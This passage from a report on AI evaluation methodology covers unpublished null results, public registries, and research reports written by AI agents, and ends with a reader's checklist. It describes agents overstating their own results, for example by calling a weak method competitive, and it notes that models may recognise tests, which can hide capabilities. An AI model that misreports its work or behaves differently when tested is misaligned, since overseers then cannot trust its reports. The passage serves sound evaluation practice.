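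NIST is working on its own guidance for such studies. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, announced a first draft on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February 2027. The guidance would be a good place for a rule about null results.

### Results that nobody publishes

An accurate report can still mislead if similar studies with different results go unpublished. Readers usually cannot tell how many such studies there are, or how many had null results.

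In most sciences, the unpublished studies are usually those that found no effect. An AI developer has the same reason to leave out a null result when it tests a new safeguard, but when it tests for dangerous capabilities, it may instead leave out a test that found one. Readers who do not know what a developer left out therefore cannot assume that the published results exaggerate the effects.

Inconclusive studies are worth publishing because their results can be combined. If a model gives no help, a trial the size of Active Site's has only about a one-in-three chance of ruling out a 5-point uplift. Six such trials together would include about 460 people in each group, enough to rule it out about 90% of the time. This works only if the trials are similar enough to combine and all six teams publish. If teams publish only when the AI group does better, the combined estimate will be too high.

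Public registries help because anyone can search them for plans that never led to a report. Developers who run hundreds of internal tests could also publish a table with one row per test, giving its purpose, the number of tasks or people, and the estimate with its interval. They could withhold dangerous details, as ISED recommends, without hiding that a test took place.

### Reports written by AI agents

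AI agents now write research reports as well as run experiments, and their reports can have the same faults as people's. For example, an agent might describe a new training method as competitive with an existing one when the new method achieved only a small part of the existing method's gain.

Some evidence suggests that agents judge their own work poorly. In a study summarised in MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. MINT lists poor judgement of what was good enough to publish among the main failures. An agent with that weakness might overrate its results without misreporting any numbers.

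Evaluators can reduce the risk by giving the agent the sentences they wrote before the study and letting it fill in only the numbers. A person should then check each number against the logs and each claim against the plan. The finished paper alone is not enough for this. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor did no better than chance without the logs and code.

### A reader's checklist

These questions apply to reports by people and by AI agents. A warning sign is a reason to look for the missing information before relying on the claim, but it doesn't prove the result is wrong.

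| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| What did the evaluators predict, and when? | The prediction first appears beside the result, with no dated plan |
| Did they follow the plan? | An outcome in the plan is missing from the report, or nobody lists the departures |
| How many prompts, models and analyses did they try? | The report describes one set-up and does not mention a pilot |
| What is the comparison? | A success or failure rate appears with no control condition |
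| How large is the effect? | The report gives only a p-value, or says "four times better" without both rates |
| What do the error bars or intervals include? | The bars have no label, or cover only repeated runs when the claim is about general ability |
| How many independent results are there? | Thousands of scores come from a few tasks, templates or people |
| If the report says "no effect", how large an effect do the data rule out? | The only evidence is a non-significant test |
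| Could the evaluation have detected an effect? | There is no positive control, or the model often refused or recognised the test |
| Does the headline match what the evaluators tested? | A test of written answers becomes a claim about weapons, or a result for an old model becomes a claim about AI in general |
| Who chose which results to publish? | A developer reports its own tests without saying how many others it ran |
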